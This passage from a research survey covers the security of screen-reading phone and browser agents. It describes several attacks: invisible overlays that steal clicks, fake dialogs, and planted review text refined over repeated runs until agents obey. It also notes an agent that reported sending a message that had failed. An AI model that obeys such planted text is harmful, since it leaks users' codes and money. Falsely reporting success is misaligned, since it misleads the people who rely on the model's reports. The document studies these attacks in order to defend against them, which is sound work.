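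If the agent responds to a false alarm by taking a new screenshot and choosing its action again, the alarm would typically delay the task by a few seconds instead of ending it. On a page with a continuously playing video, though, the agent might never get to click.

The check would also take longer on a phone than on Xu's virtual machine, which captured a screenshot in about 50 milliseconds. With Android's standard streaming command, the second screenshot could be nearly a second old by the time the agent tapped, so a phone version would need a faster way to capture the screen.

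### An overlay with no visible pixels

The check stopped only 1 of 45 trials of the transparent web-page layer, and only because the browser's animation happened to trigger it. The layer covered the whole page but had no colour, so the screenshots before and after were identical. When the agent clicked "Place Order", the layer received the click and submitted the form to the attacker's address.

None of the three comparisons could have detected this. The patch and the rest of the screen looked the same, and the layer was part of the page, so it did not appear in the list of windows. Liu and colleagues' method of comparing the target with stored pictures of buttons would have the same problem, because the real button would still be visible. Xu proposes also checking the page's DOM, but did not build that check.

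### Recording changes in a web page

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that works inside the browser. The researchers first tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. Between the agent observing the page and acting on it, some pages moved or covered a button, some changed a price or stock level, and others let a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expire.

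Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed only the five in which a button moved or something covered it. These three tell the browser which element to click instead of giving coordinates, so the click follows an element that moves and usually fails if the element disappears. Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed those five cases. On Android, Droidrun chooses an element from the accessibility data but then taps the coordinates of its centre, so it gained no protection against action rebinding.

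Some of the 14 cases are weak examples of an attack. On Yahoo Finance, an agent that read a share price failed if the price changed before the agent reported it. A person could fail in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues' defence uses two functions built into browsers. `MutationObserver` records elements that scripts add or remove and changes to text or selected attributes, including an element's class, its link address and whether it is disabled or hidden. `ResizeObserver` records changes in the size of visible elements. Both start when the agent observes the page and run while the model chooses an action. Immediately before acting, the program checks both records. If they are empty, it carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action, clears the records and alerts the user.

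The researchers added this check to one agent, OpenAI's sample computer-use program, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent failed every case in at least one run, and a written warning to be careful about page changes made no difference. The check prevented failures in all 140 runs and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

Those results count a cancelled action as a success, even if the agent never finishes the task. The agent took about 10 to 15 seconds to plan each action, while the prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap change every few seconds, so the records would almost never be empty and the check would keep cancelling the agent's actions. The check can also stop an agent from submitting an expired password, but the agent would still be too slow to submit a valid one.

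Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as refreshed adverts, can trigger alerts, but they do not give a false-alarm rate. The rate could be high on commercial websites, because the check reacts to recorded changes anywhere on the page. Limiting it to changes near the target, or to information the decision depends on, would reduce interruptions. But the program would then need to know what the decision depends on, because a new price can make a purchase wrong even when the "Buy" button stays the same.

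### Whether the browser check would catch the invisible overlay

Neither study tested whether the browser check catches Xu's transparent layer, so what follows is inferred from the two designs. The result depends on how the layer becomes active. If a script adds the layer to the page during the gap, `MutationObserver` should record a new element and the check should cancel the click. `MutationObserver` should also record the change if the script activates an existing layer by altering its class or "hidden" attribute.

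Xu's layer was hidden until a script changed its display style from "none" to "block". The attributes that Jiang and colleagues list do not include "style", and they say they left out cosmetic changes to reduce noise. If their list is complete, `MutationObserver` would probably miss a direct style change.

`ResizeObserver` might also miss an overlay with a fixed position. Jiang and colleagues say that an overlay changes the dimensions of the elements beneath it, but a fixed-position overlay normally leaves them unchanged. The program starts observing elements when they become visible, which could create a record of the overlay itself. It is unclear whether this would happen, because the description does not explain how the program detects that an element has become visible.

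A more direct check would query the browser for the element that would receive a click at the chosen coordinates, once when the program takes the screenshot and again just before the click. If the element changed from the "Place Order" button to a transparent layer, the program would cancel the click, regardless of how the layer had become active. Adverts elsewhere on the page would not affect the check. It would miss a script that replaced the button's function without altering its appearance or its place in the page. Neither study tested this approach.

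### The remaining tenth of a second

A page can still change after the check and before the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this interval at about 0.13 seconds. They also modelled an attacker who knows that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely. If the remaining interval lasts *w* seconds and is shorter than *b* − *a*, the attacker's best chance with a single change is

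*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the simple model gives a success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent. In practice, a change timed at 13 seconds succeeded in only 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds in 3 of 1,000. Real planning times evidently did not follow the model. A change that comes too early also triggers an alert, so an attacker cannot keep guessing without being noticed.

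These figures apply to attackers who cannot tell when the agent is about to click. Some agents move the pointer to the target before clicking, and a web page can respond to that movement. An attacker could use it to time the attack instead of guessing, but the trials did not test this.

To close the interval completely, the browser would have to perform the check and the click as one operation. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the agent send a condition with each click, such as the identity and position of the intended element. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise return an error so the agent could look again. Another proposal is to briefly freeze the area around the target during the click. Browsers do not currently offer either function to agents.

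## Having the operating system vouch for screen and input

Hidden-text filters and last-moment checks try to infer from a finished image what went into it. The operating system already has that information because it assembled the image.

On Android, each window has its own layer, and the system's compositor stacks the layers to make the image on the display. The compositor has a record of which app owns each layer, where the layer sits and how transparent it is, but a screenshot keeps only the resulting pixels. Android also has better information about input than any app, since every touch passes through the system, whether it came from a finger or a program.

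Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should rely on system state, delivered through an interface that apps cannot imitate. They write that third-party agents currently have no trusted indicator for telling a genuine Android dialog from an app's copy. An agent can check over ADB which app is in the foreground, but this takes a separate request from the screenshot, and the screen may change between the two.

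### What a guarantee would include

The most useful addition would be a list showing which app owns each window on screen at the moment the screenshot is taken. Suppose a malicious app has laid text at 3 per cent opacity over a railway app. Android would return the screenshot with entries for the railway app's window and for a nearly transparent full-screen window that belongs to a different app. The control program could then stop, or ask for an image without the second window. This check would need no text recognition and no threshold for faintness, so it would work equally well at 1 per cent opacity. It would also expose a fake login page, because the page's owner would not be the app that the agent meant to open.

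For security prompts, Zhang and colleagues suggest signed interface elements, or dialogs drawn by a protected part of the phone. Signing each button would not be enough, since a valid signature on a button doesn't rule out another window covering it. The system would have to draw the whole dialog, keep other windows from covering it, and sign a record of the text and the answer.

A virtual display is a screen that exists only in memory. An agent can operate an app there while the user does something else on the real screen, and the user's private notifications need not appear in the agent's screenshots. But a separate display does not by itself keep other apps out. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* with Doubao Mobile Assistant, a ByteDance agent that phone makers build into the system. When Doubao opened Gmail on a virtual display, a malicious helper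 app with overlay and accessibility permissions detected this and drew a false "Network Lag" notice on that display only. Doubao pressed the notice's "Refresh" button and then waited for the page to load.

A person who opened Gmail on the main screen would not have seen the notice, so the virtual display made the attack harder to discover. Zou and colleagues write that the press could trigger a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription, but their published screenshots end with the agent waiting. A display meant to isolate an agent has to block windows from apps the agent did not open there.

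Apps would also benefit if Android vouched for input by labelling each one with its source, because its existing input verification does not tell them whether a person or an agent made a touch. Zou and colleagues point out that an app's defences against malware may therefore treat a legitimate agent as an attack, so the developer has to weaken the defences or block agents altogether. Apps cannot reliably guess the source from behaviour, because *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a system-level agent can control both the touches and the motion-sensor readings that an app receives.

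The table sets out what each guarantee should stop. It is reasoned from how Android works, not from tests.

| Guarantee | Should stop | Would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Window owners supplied with the image | Hidden text in another app's overlay, fake login pages | Deceptive content in the intended app's own window |
| Protected system dialogs | Imitations of Android's prompts, if the agent checks the signature | Imitations of an ordinary app's prompts |
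| Virtual display that refuses other apps' windows | Overlays and pop-ups from other apps | A misleading email or web page |
| Input labelled by source | Another program's input passing as the user's or the agent's | A tap the agent sends after reading a misleading screen |

### What phones and computers already offer

Some of these pieces have reached products. Wang and colleagues cite Google's Android Computer Control and Gemini's multi-step tasks as examples of agents that read and operate apps through the operating system. Google announced the Gemini feature in February 2026. In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing an "agent workspace" for Windows 11, in which an agent works in a separate session under its own account. Zhang and colleagues note that iOS gives apps no way to draw over one another, so iPhones have less need for a defence against overlays.

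App functions let an agent operate an app without using the screen. The app's developer publishes an operation such as "create a note" with named inputs, and the agent calls it and gets back a result. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions both work this way. An overlay cannot alter the result, and the agent does not have to judge from a screenshot whether the operation succeeded. However, the agent can do only what the developer has published. When Google introduced AppFunctions with Android 16, it also reserved the permission to call them for privileged system apps, which excluded agent frameworks that run on a PC.

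### Doubao's privileges

Access to the system does not make a built-in agent check what it sees. Zou and colleagues examined the permissions of Doubao's component for operating apps, which can read the frame buffer and inject input. It can also list, reorder and close other apps' tasks, and host apps on virtual displays. The researchers call this "God Mode" and warn that anyone who compromised the agent would control the phone.

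One of the permissions should also allow Doubao to capture windows that an app has marked as secure. But in the researchers' tests, the marking still blocked Doubao's screenshots, so the agent does less in practice than its permissions allow. Doubao also refused to delete emails or transfer money, and ByteDance had removed banking and messaging apps from the set the agent would operate.

Even so, Doubao opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail when the user asked for the real ones. In another test, the user asked it to check a recent email, and it tapped a link in a phishing message. When the link failed to open inside the email app, Doubao copied the address and opened it in a browser. These are single demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. Doubao relied on icons, names and links, but the counterfeit apps would have been easy to detect from their signatures. Android records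 which key signed each installed app, and a counterfeit cannot carry the real developer's signature.

### Aura

Zou and colleagues' own proposal, Aura, goes further than certifying the screen by having agents mostly stop using it. A *system agent* interprets the user's request and plans the task, but it cannot operate other apps. Each app supplies an *app agent*, which runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs for its part of the task. A privileged component, the Agent Kernel, carries every message between the agents and decides whether to allow sensitive actions.

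Each agent has an identity card

*C* = Sign(*R*, *ID* ‖ *K* ‖ *S*)

Here *R* is the signing key of a registry that system vendors and phone makers run, and ‖ again joins values. *ID* identifies the developer, the app and the user, *K* is the agent's public key, and *S* lists the maximum permissions the agent can ever have, including the internet addresses it may contact. If a calculator's card does not include access to contacts, the kernel refuses any request for them, regardless of a language model's output. The private key that matches *K* stays in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot read.

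The phone also checks the kernel at power-on. Each stage of the start-up software verifies the next. An altered kernel does not load, and the phone then runs without agents.

Buying a train ticket would go roughly like this:

1. The system agent turns the request into a plan and asks the kernel for the railway's app agent.
2. The kernel checks both identity cards and gives each agent a session token that works only from that agent's own process.
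3. The app agent searches for trains and returns the results with a signature and a timestamp.
4. The kernel verifies the signature and passes the results to the system agent, marked as outside information.
5. When an agent tries to pay, the kernel pauses the payment. It checks the request against *S* and checks whether any detail came from outside information. If one did, it asks the user.
6. A language model then judges whether the payment fits the original request, and the kernel records what happened.

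The fifth step uses taint tracking, which labels a piece of data and passes the label on to anything an agent derives from it. A price copied from a web page into a note would still carry the label when the agent later used it in a payment. Aura also treats network requests and writes to storage as sensitive. Many of these must include outside information, so the kernel could end up asking the user very often. Zou and colleagues do not report how often it asked. They describe an optional faster mode in which the kernel approves one action of a given type and then lets later ones run before it has finished checking them, so an alert could come too late to stop a payment.

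A signature on the search results shows that they came from the railway's app agent, but not that the price is right. The limits in *S* are fixed rules, but other parts of the kernel depend on language models to judge correctly. For example, to keep instructions in a web page from taking effect, the kernel wraps the page's text in tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, but the model may not comply.

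### What the Aura tests measured

The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, an existing set of tests for phone agents. In 45 of the tasks, the right response was to avoid doing something harmful.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Harmful tasks carried out | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
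| Average time per ordinary task | 441 s | 513 s | 69 s |

The large difference in the table is weak evidence that the kernel caused it. Aura ran on a simulated phone, with mock functions in place of real apps and Gemini 3 Flash as its model, while Doubao had to navigate real screens. The researchers did not test Aura with the kernel switched off, so the kernel's share of the improvement is unknown. Its overhead is also unknown, because the 69 seconds reflects both the time saved by not processing screenshots and any time the checks added.

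The security test also included no attacks on the screen, such as overlays, fake login pages or tampered screenshots. Only ten of the 45 harmful tasks involved instructions hidden in content, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Their failures came in the other 35, which tested privacy, bias, offensiveness and ethics. In one example, the user asks the agent to forward a memo containing a passcode and a note that the passcode must not be shared. Doubao sent the memo, while Aura's kernel blocked it. Blocking it was useful, but no attacker was involved, and a better model might have done the same without a new operating system. With so few tasks, Aura's true failure rate on this kind of test could be as high as about 15 per cent.

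The case for structured functions is stronger. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions of Doubao reported sending a message even though the screen clearly showed that it had failed. An agent is much less likely to make this mistake when a function returns "failed". But on one ordinary task Aura called the same function repeatedly until the 800-second limit, and on another the model that judges actions blocked a harmless one.

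### AOHP

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AOHP*, took a more practical route by modifying Android itself. The Android Open Harness Project keeps existing apps working and gives an agent four ways to use them: published functions, commands, a structured description of the screen or, when nothing better is available, an ordinary picture of the screen. Agents work on virtual displays in the background. The system also stores short-lived notifications, which an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds could easily miss.

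AOHP's security mechanism protects private data from the agent. Before a screen reaches the model, the system replaces a card number with a placeholder containing only the label "payment card" and a random identifier. The real number stays in a vault. To pay, the agent requests that a trusted component enter the card in a particular field. The component checks the policy, prompts the user if necessary and fills in the number without exposing it to the model. Taint tracking then follows the number, so the system can intervene if another app tries to send it somewhere.

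This would limit what a misled model could give away and keep card numbers out of a cloud provider's logs. But the card number still has to appear in the payment app's text field, where stock Android would report it to any enabled accessibility service. Zhao and colleagues could change that in their version of Android, but they do not describe doing so.

They tested AOHP with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on 30 tasks in real apps. The agent fully completed 20 tasks on AOHP and 13 on stock Android. With partial credit, its average completion rate was 75.6 per cent against 54.4. Eleven tasks succeeded on both systems, which means that two of the 13 that worked on stock Android did not fully work on AOHP. For those eleven, the total costs were:

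| | Stock Android | AOHP |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 33.9 minutes | 18.9 minutes |
| Calls to tools | 233 | 129 |
| Requests to the language model | 273 | 143 |
| Tokens (units of text the model processes) | 7.1 million | 3.4 million |

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and chose ones that require the abilities AOHP adds. For example, five of the 30 have the agent wait for an event such as a text message or the end of a timer. The improvement may therefore be smaller on a typical user's tasks.

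To test security, the AOHP researchers built a payment app, marked its sensitive fields and checked five behaviours. AOHP passed all five checks. It hid account details, allowed ordinary actions, asked for consent before payments, refused requests outside its policy and removed private details from notifications. These results show that the mechanism works when an app's developer has labelled everything correctly. Most apps have no such labels, so AOHP would have to guess which of their data is private. The researchers did not test this, nor did they try an overlay or a hidden instruction.

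It is also unclear how much the vault was used during the 30 tasks. Several tasks depend on phone numbers or login codes, and in one the agent must give the last four digits of a contact's number. Zhao and colleagues say the information-flow protection was available to the agent in these runs, but they don't say which values the system hid from it.

### Objections to putting trust in the system

The most immediate difficulty is supporting existing apps. Aura needs each app's maker to write an app agent. AOHP can fall back on the ordinary screen, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs better support for apps that draw their own interfaces or try to block automation. The fallback also brings back the original problem, because the agent again depends on a picture of the screen, and the paper describes no check on which app drew each part of it.

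Another worry is how much code everyone would have to trust. Aura's kernel handles identity, filtering, memory, permissions and records, and a mistake in it could affect every agent on the phone. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a much smaller trusted core that does little besides allocate isolated memory. The core accepts no general requests from agents while they run, which leaves few openings for an attack. But a core that small cannot judge whether a payment matches what the user wanted, so a larger, less protected program has to make that judgement.

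Another reply is that agents already amount to a large trusted core. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), five widely used agents on developers' machines manage files, processes and network connections much as an operating system does, yet they act with the user's full authority and check requests only when the model calls a tool. If that is right, moving the checks into the system would add less risk than it seems, provided the agent loses its broad permissions. Wang and colleagues similarly advise against letting one component control both input and sensor data. An operating system that added Aura's kernel but kept Doubao's permissions would have the drawbacks of both.

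Vendors would also gain a lot of control. In Aura, whoever runs the registry can refuse an agent an identity card or revoke one, and an independent project such as AppAgent might never get one. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a similar kernel that developers can build into an agent or run alongside it without waiting for a phone maker. It still relies on a registry, though, and a program outside the operating system cannot tell which app drew a pixel unless the system provides that information. Android could instead tell any agent the user approves which app owns each window, much as it lets users approve access to the accessibility service. Malware would then ask for the same approval, but a list of window owners is far less dangerous than the power to inject taps.

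App makers may not cooperate. On the Nubia M153 phone, Doubao had permission to inject input into other apps. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, report that its automation set off security measures in apps such as WeChat, which restricted users' accounts. They attribute the conflict to lost advertising revenue, because an agent that goes straight to its goal skips the ads. Labelled input would not resolve this conflict, and it would make agents easier to block. Zou and colleagues hope that apps will publish functions and compete to serve agents. Some shops and booking services may well want to, but an app that makes money from its users' attention has little reason to.

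### What agent projects could fix without Android's help

Zhang and colleagues' results are less bleak than their description of the weaknesses as "fundamental architectural flaws" rather than simple implementation defects. MobA already resists screenshot tampering and Open-AutoGLM already resists command injection, so if each project copied the other's fix, both would resist both attacks. Sending typed text only to the intended keyboard would also stop broadcast interception. These changes to the agent's own software or settings would stop three of the seven attacks, and painting over the hidden corners of the screenshot should stop a fourth.

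The system's help matters most for the other three. An agent can look for faint text and check which app is in front, but it has to infer what Android could report directly. It also can't stop an accessibility service from reading ordinary text in somebody else's app.

Zhang and colleagues first contacted companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, about the flaws, but the affected projects were not clearly within the scope of the companies' security teams. The projects' repositories had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the researchers used public contacts and outside reporting services, with a 90-day deadline where feasible. Zhang told The Hacker News that the maintainers had not replied, and the site found that the vulnerable code was still in place on 17 July 2026.

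A new Android interface would also depend on the projects' maintainers. If Google released a screenshot function that listed every window's owner, each project would have to add code to call it and use the result. Google could avoid this by changing the existing command, for example by having `screencap` leave out other apps' nearly transparent overlays unless the caller asks for them. Agents that use the command would then benefit without an update, although software testers who rely on exact screenshots might object.

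## Limiting what the agent may do when the screen cannot be trusted

A hostile message in a real chat app passes every check described so far. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest message from a landlord and reply, but an attacker has taken over the landlord's account and sent a message asking for a login code. The chat app drew the message in its own window, so the screenshot is authentic and Android would correctly identify the app that owns the window. The accessibility data contains the same words as the screenshot, and nothing changes between the screenshot and the tap. The agent may still send the code, even though the phone is working properly.

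Better perception does not help here, because the message really is on the screen. The attacker controls what the agent reads but not what the user asked for, so some designers treat every screen as possibly hostile and permit only actions that the user's request justifies.

### Attack text in ordinary posts

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models act on text that any app user could post. They took 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon and X, and found where user-written content appears, such as reviews and comments. An image-editing model then added attack text there in the app's usual style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots, each paired with an invented user request and one of 11 attacker goals, such as making the agent follow an account, enable a permission or wait.

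Five general-purpose vision-language models each chose one action per screenshot. The share of cases in which they chose the attacker's action ranged from 23.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's aim made far more difference than the model. Text that read like routine guidance worked best, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed 88 per cent of the messages designed to make it wait. The group of attacks that included making a model follow an account or enable a permission succeeded 17 to 26 per cent of the time.

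These rates probably include some ordinary mistakes, because the researchers did not run the models on the same screens without the attack text. They also worded each request so that at least three places on the screen were reasonable to tap, including every place they might put attack text. They intended this to separate manipulation from misreading the screen. For attacks that try to make the model tap something, it seems to make manipulation harder to identify, since a model could tap the attacker's comment simply because the request was vague.

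Guo and colleagues also tried using a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a filter. It assessed whether each screenshot was authentic and unmodified, based on signs such as fonts, colours and alignment. It flagged 58.7 per cent of the attacks, but also 36.5 per cent of the clean screenshots. If errors were independent, about 99 per cent of ten-screen tasks would set off at least one false alarm. Accepting only the filter's most confident verdicts lowered the false-alarm rate to 33.3 per cent, but also lowered the share of attacks caught to 47.2 per cent.

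The filter should do even worse against a real attack. The researchers' image editor left small flaws that the filter could find, but a comment posted through the app has none because the app draws it like any other comment.

### Messages refined by trial and error

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks instead of single screens. Its tool runs the agent on a task without an attack and records the agent's route. It then picks the screen on that route where a hostile message is most likely to matter, usually just before an important decision. The tool writes several messages, records how the agent reacts and rewrites them, using up to 15 live runs per task.

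Following the agent's own route matters because an agent that never opens the hostile message looks safe. When a security researcher chose in advance where to place the attack, the three agents never encountered it in 12.0, 13.3 and 22.9 per cent of tasks. The tool reduced these rates to between 3.6 and 6.0 per cent.

The 83 attacks cover 12 apps. In 44 attacks, the attack text appeared as content such as an email or a product review. In the other 39, a modified app displayed a false dialog. Two of the three agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of these also used a smaller model, UI-Ins-7B, to locate buttons. The third agent used GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which is small enough to run on a device.

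| How the researchers wrote the attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from an earlier set of tests | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Single attempt by a language model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Refined over up to 15 runs | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

The last row shows the chance that the search finds a working attack within 15 runs, which is much higher than the chance that any one message works. On Gemini alone, the search took 7.9 runs on average and stopped at its first success, so at most about one run in eight succeeded. A real attacker could run the same kind of search in advance, but would have to guess which agent the victim uses and what the victim will ask it to do.

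The way success was counted also affects the figures. A false dialog counted as a success as soon as the agent pressed "Accept", whatever would have happened next. About a third of the attacks aimed to stop the agent from finishing its task, and some of their successes may be ordinary failures, because Gemini failed 45.4 per cent of tasks without any attack. Ordinary failures would not count as successes for attacks that aimed to steal or change data, which succeeded in 85 to 92 per cent of cases.

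Many victims would not notice a successful attack. Of the tasks that Gemini could complete without an attack, it still completed 68.1 per cent when an attack succeeded. For example, a user who checks only that the agent booked a table would miss an email that the attack caused it to send.

Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to rate 20 successful attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. Messages averaged 4.3 and dialogs 4.7 for realistic appearance, but only 3.2 and 3.4 for how reasonable the requested action seemed. An attacker can copy an app's look convincingly, but the action is harder to disguise, which is a good reason to check it. The researchers suggest comparing on-screen instructions with the user's task and flagging unexpected transmissions of data. They report no results for either idea because their experiments measured attacks.

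### When the model decides whether to ask

The most familiar limit on an agent is a confirmation prompt. OpenAI's 2025 *Operator System Card* describes a browser agent that was supposed to ask before making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, such as trading shares. OpenAI relied at least partly on encouraging the model to follow this policy.

If the model decides when to ask the user for confirmation, it will ask only about actions it recognises as sensitive. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls what the model sees can influence that judgement. If a false notice describes a money transfer as a routine account check, the model may go ahead without asking. Even if it asks, it may describe the transfer wrongly, so that the user approves a different action from the one the model is about to take.

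Developers using Google's computer-use tool can write their own rules as instructions to the model. In the example in Google's guide, the model fills in the recipient and amount of a payment, then stops before pressing "Send". A model that obeys this rule could still send the money if a deceptive page labelled the final button "Next".

In the other version, an internal safety system classifies each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. It covers seven categories, including payments, messages and new accounts, and developers can ask to switch some of them off. Using this system is better than leaving the decision to the model that chose the action. But if the system relies on the same screenshot, the false notice might mislead it too.

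The developer's program also has to show the user the prompt and act on the answer. Google's sample function prints an explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for the user. It is evidently a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have no confirmation step.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether an action needs confirmation should depend on what the action does. In practice, ordinary code applies this rule. If the rule covers every payment, the code stops each one for confirmation, even if text on the screen describes it as routine.

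### Checking a payment against the request

Suppose a user types, "Pay Maria Santos €45 for dinner", and the phone has a payment app that publishes a function with two inputs, the recipient's account and the amount. The check could work like this:

1. Before the agent takes its first screenshot, the control program turns the request into a record. It takes the amount from the user's words, Maria's account from the user's saved payees, and the payment app's identity from the user's settings. The app's identity includes its signing key, so a counterfeit with the same name and icon does not match.
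2. The user sees the record on the host and approves it. A malicious app on the phone cannot cover a window on another computer.
3. The agent carries out the task. It may read Maria's messages, including any false ones.
4. When the agent requests a payment, the code compares the request with the record. It allows the payment only if

*app* = *app*₀ and *recipient* = *recipient*₀ and *amount* = *amount*₀ and *n* = 0

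Here the values marked ₀ come from the record, and *n* is the number of payments already made for this task. The code does not read the screen or call a model.

| Payment the agent requests | What differs from the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €45 to Maria's saved account | Nothing | Allowed |
| €450 to Maria's saved account | Amount | Refused |
| €45 to a "new account" given in a message | Recipient | Refused |
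| €45 through a counterfeit payment app | Signing key | Refused |
| A second €45 to Maria's saved account | *n* is now 1 | Refused |

A language model could do the first step, since people phrase requests in many ways. Like the planner in Foerster and colleagues' design, it would see only the user's words, so a hostile screen could not influence it. It could still misread the request, so the user approves the record.

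The method fails when the user's request leaves out details that the agent must read from the screen. If the request is "Pay Maria what she says I owe", the record has a recipient but no amount. The code can then show the user the exact amount it is about to send, again on the host, and wait for approval. This is much safer than showing a summary written by the model, but if an attacker has taken over Maria's account and named a believable sum, the user may well approve it.

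A bigger difficulty is that many GUI agents never call a payment function. They tap a point on the screen, and the code receives only coordinates, such as (540, 1820). Without some description of the screen, it can't determine whether the tap opens a menu or sends €450. The developer could forbid the agent to tap anything in a payment app and leave those steps to the user. This is safe but gives up much of the convenience.

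### Lists of permitted apps and sites

A simpler rule is for the agent to keep a list of expected apps for each task and act only in those. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. To write a note, for example, the agent would need the notes app and perhaps the keyboard's settings, but not a shopping app.

The program has to check the foreground app against the list immediately before each tap, as well as when the agent opens an app. A list that governs only which apps the agent opens would not stop Qian and colleagues' app-switching attack, and in their study such a restriction even helped the attacker.

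Current products have lists of this kind, though mostly for websites and desktop programs, and usually for a whole workspace or user instead of a single task. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes the controls for Codex, which can operate programs on macOS and Windows. An administrator can block all apps by default, then allow particular ones. If two rules conflict, the blocking rule applies, and an employee's approval cannot override it. For ordinary Windows programs, a rule must name the verified publisher and product, because a filename alone would be easy to imitate. Doubao's mistake with counterfeit apps shows that phones need protection against imitations too.

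For individual users, OpenAI has Codex ask before it uses each app. The user can choose "Always allow" to stop further requests for that app.

Guidance for developers who build their own agents is similar. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises them to decide in advance which sites, accounts and actions the agent can reach, and to keep a person involved in high-impact actions. For tasks on the internet, OpenAI also recommends network rules that allow only the sites the task requires. Google says a list of prohibited sites is a good starting point, but a list of permitted sites is more secure. It also offers a scan for hidden instructions in screenshots, which developers must turn on.

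Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommends a dedicated virtual machine with few privileges, a list of permitted domains and human confirmation of consequential decisions. Anthropic recommends these precautions because its model, Claude, though trained to resist commands in web pages and images, sometimes follows them even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

This advice is harder to follow on a phone. An agent in a fresh virtual machine has no private messages to leak, but people want a phone agent because their contacts, accounts and messages are on the phone.

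A list of permitted apps also does not stop an attack that stays inside one of them. For example, a message in a chat app can contain an instruction to forward another conversation in the same app. Jin and colleagues designed their attacks to follow the normal course of each task instead of starting something unrelated, so an app list would probably have stopped few of them. In the 36 cases where the user's task involved only one app, the attacks succeeded 76 to 82 per cent of the time.

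### Blocked tasks, extra prompts and delay

The payment rule takes almost no computing time, because comparing four values is far quicker than one call to a model. However, a strict rule also refuses legitimate payments, such as when a delivery charge raises the total by €2 or when Maria really has changed banks. Allowing the amount to vary by 5 per cent would let some delivery charges through, but would also let an attacker take the extra 5 per cent.

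One of Aura's 35 ordinary tasks was mistakenly refused, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. The refusal came from a model's judgement, so it is weak evidence of how often fixed rules would block legitimate work.

The number of prompts depends on how much the rule covers. The tasks in Jin and colleagues' source collection take 27.8 steps on average, so a user who had to approve every step would answer about 28 prompts per task. A rule that covers only payments and outgoing messages might produce one or two per task. Google's categories include cookie notices, which could interrupt an agent on many sites.

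Products offer ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. With "Always allow", one decision covers every later task in an app, including those that begin with a hostile message. OpenAI lets an ordinary website approval last for one turn or a whole conversation, and can have an automatic reviewer handle some browser requests. These options make the agent more convenient, but the person may never see a request they needed to check.

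Waiting for the user to answer can take longer than everything else the agent does. If the user has put the phone away, a task that needs 20 seconds of model time may wait an hour for approval. A program can save time by asking the user for decisions at the start, as in the payment example, but this works only when the user already knows the details.

### What the rules still need to know

People who put perception first can reasonably reply that a rule is only as reliable as the facts it receives. The code can get the name of the foreground app from Android, but to judge a tap inside that app, it also needs to know what the button does and what the fields contain. If it takes those facts from the agent's description of the screen, an attacker who can mislead the agent can get around the rule. Using an app's published functions avoids this problem, but most apps do not offer them for every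 action.

A permitted action can also reach the wrong target, for example if an attacker swaps the button after the rule has approved the tap. A rule that limits the agent's actions also cannot stop a malicious app from reading a password as the agent types it, because the app carries out the theft.

Rules about recipients also don't stop an agent from sending private information to someone it is allowed to contact. If a user allows an agent to message Maria, an attacker's note could cause it to include a login code in an otherwise normal reply. The message would pass the check because the app and recipient both match the record. To catch this, the program would have to inspect the text for private information, or track where each part of it came from, as Aura does.

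Some attacks need no forbidden action. One aim in Guo and colleagues' study was to make the agent give an answer the attacker had chosen. If a user asks which of two heaters is safer and a planted review determines the answer, the agent has only read a page and reported back. Payment rules and app lists don't apply, and the user may then buy the wrong heater in person.

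## Whether accessibility data is an independent check on the screen

Enforcing a rule about an agent's taps requires knowing what each button does. Accessibility data could provide this without relying on the model's reading of the screenshot, and it is also the natural second source to check the screenshot against. Researchers disagree about how far to trust it. Zhang and colleagues include comparing sources among the protections agents need, while Deivasigamani and colleagues treat the accessibility tree as a route for attacks.

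Comparing accessibility data with the screenshot helps only if the data covers most of what is on the screen and the attacker does not control both.

### How many elements have a description

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures one kind of gap in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico, collected in 2017, contains 66,261 screens from a broad range of free apps. AndroidControl dates from 2024, and the paper analyses 49,822 of its screens, recorded while people carried out tasks.

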